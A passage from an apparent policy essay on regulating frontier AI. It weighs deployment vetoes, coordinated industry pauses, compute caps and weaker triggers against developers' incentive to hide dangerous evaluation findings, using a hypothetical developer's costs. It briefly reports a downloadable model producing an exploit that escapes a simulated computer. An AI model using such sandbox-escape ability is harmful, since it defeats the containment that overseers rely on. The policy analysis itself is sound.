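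An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a weaker system in the United States, a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. A developer that declines the review might face a restriction, but it can't be sure that it will.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) suggests ways for a government agency to block unsafe models. Provos warns that it could lead to a "court-enforced deployment veto", but Anthropic lists court enforcement as one of several optional safeguards against overreach, and the agency could instead impose remedies directly.

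The agency could act on four kinds of violation:

1. The developer hasn't completed and published the required safety reports and independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with their safeguards.

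It could then fine the developer, stop it from deploying more models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Under the court version, it would have to sue to obtain these remedies. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, a provisional restriction could take effect immediately but would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

The first three violations amount to a default restriction on poorly tested models, so Larkfield couldn't gain by skipping the test or giving the evaluator only two days. The fourth restores the incentive to stay silent, because writing "significant risk" in an assessment could stop a release. A developer could avoid the restriction by adding safeguards, which is a better response than silence. However, the remedies cover deployment and don't address halting training. Another optional safeguard would prevent the agency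 from acting on its own view of the risk, so it would depend on the conclusions of the developer and the evaluator.

Anthropic later shared a draft bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Department of Commerce could seek to halt a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Evaluators would have to report imminent risks to the department within 72 hours, giving it a source of findings other than the developer.

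If that summary is complete, the draft drops the most useful part of the framework, because a missing evaluation wouldn't be enough to block a model. The department would have to show danger, and it would have less evidence if nobody had tested properly. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July, would go further in one respect by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development, not just its releases, over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

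### Pausing the whole industry

Under the coordinated pausing scheme, one developer's finding would make its competitors pause too. Suppose $1.2 billion of Larkfield's $3 billion loss comes from delay and $1.8 billion from losing ground to competitors. If a pause applies equally to every developer, Larkfield loses only the $1.2 billion, and the penalty needed to make it report falls from $10 billion to $4 billion.

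Larkfield would probably lose some of its lead anyway, because the scheme pauses only similar models. A competitor six months behind could keep working until its model came close to Larkfield's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models pauses between countries, finds that a pause late in development can let the follower catch up with the leader, and that each side still has an incentive to advance secretly. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model "very substantial".

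An industry-wide pause also gives competitors a reason to dispute the finding. If only Larkfield has to stop, its competitors benefit. If four competitors have to stop too and each loses $1.2 billion, they could avoid a combined loss of $4.8 billion by getting Larkfield's conclusion overturned. They could argue that the simulated networks were unrealistic, or that their own models aren't similar. Some of these objections might be right, so the authority would need a quick way to hear them while the pause stayed in force.

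Farmers can face a similar problem. In the Philippines, a confirmed case of African swine fever can lead the authorities to cull healthy pigs within a set radius, including those of neighbouring farmers. *Understanding the knowledge, attitudes, and practices of stakeholders* suggests that fear of this may explain why people don't report cases.

The effect on testing is more encouraging. If five developers each have a 20% chance of making a finding and all report honestly, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will trigger a pause. Larkfield's test makes a difference only if the other four find nothing, so it adds $0.1 billion to Larkfield's expected losses. The knowledge is worth $0.4 billion, so Larkfield tests. But its total expected loss from pauses is about $0.8 billion, compared with $0.6 billion if only its own findings could trigger a pause. Developers might therefore cooperate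 with the scheme once it existed but lobby hard to prevent it.

### The case for a full halt

For some dangers, a restriction of severity 0.5 averts less than half the harm, which is what the severity model assumes it averts. If a model could help someone build a devastating biological weapon, halving the number of people who can use it may not help much, and once a thief has copied the model, later restrictions can't recover it. If the harm averted rises with the cube of the severity s, a restriction of severity 0.5 averts only an eighth of the harm. Even when reporting falls as steeply as 1 − 0.8s, the best severity is then 0.94, and an authority would lose almost nothing by choosing a complete halt instead, because the halt averts 20% of the harm and the best severity averts 21%.

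Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. WLRN reports that their definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Someone has to establish that a system meets this definition, and its developer will usually know first. A ban triggered by capability therefore depends on honest reports more than a milder rule does, but it also gives developers the strongest reason not to report.

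*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that avoids this problem. Governments would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, track AI chips and verify one another's compliance, while people could keep using existing models. Developers would have no finding to hide, because the rule wouldn't depend on what a model could do. But better training methods could allow smaller runs to produce dangerous models, so the regime would also restrict research into such methods, and that research is much easier to hide than a data centre.

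Developers themselves seldom promise a full halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would pause development if they couldn't adequately control a model. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

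### The case for weaker triggers

Provos argues that restricting a model achieves little if people can get the same capability elsewhere. He reports using GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, to produce a working exploit that escapes a simulated computer. A halt at one American company would leave that model available and might send customers to it. He also thinks strict release rules protect large companies that already employ the necessary lawyers and safety staff.

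For biological weapons, he points to the practical skill an attacker needs. In a trial of 153 novices, 5.2% of those with access to advanced AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those using only the internet. He would put more effort into later steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But as he acknowledges, the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

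His argument is strongest for capabilities that have already spread. But a developer's most important findings are capabilities that no other model has, and a halt keeps such a capability from attackers until a competitor catches up. Leading developers are only a few months apart, which may be just long enough to fix the software flaws the model has found, but not to prepare for a new biological weapon.
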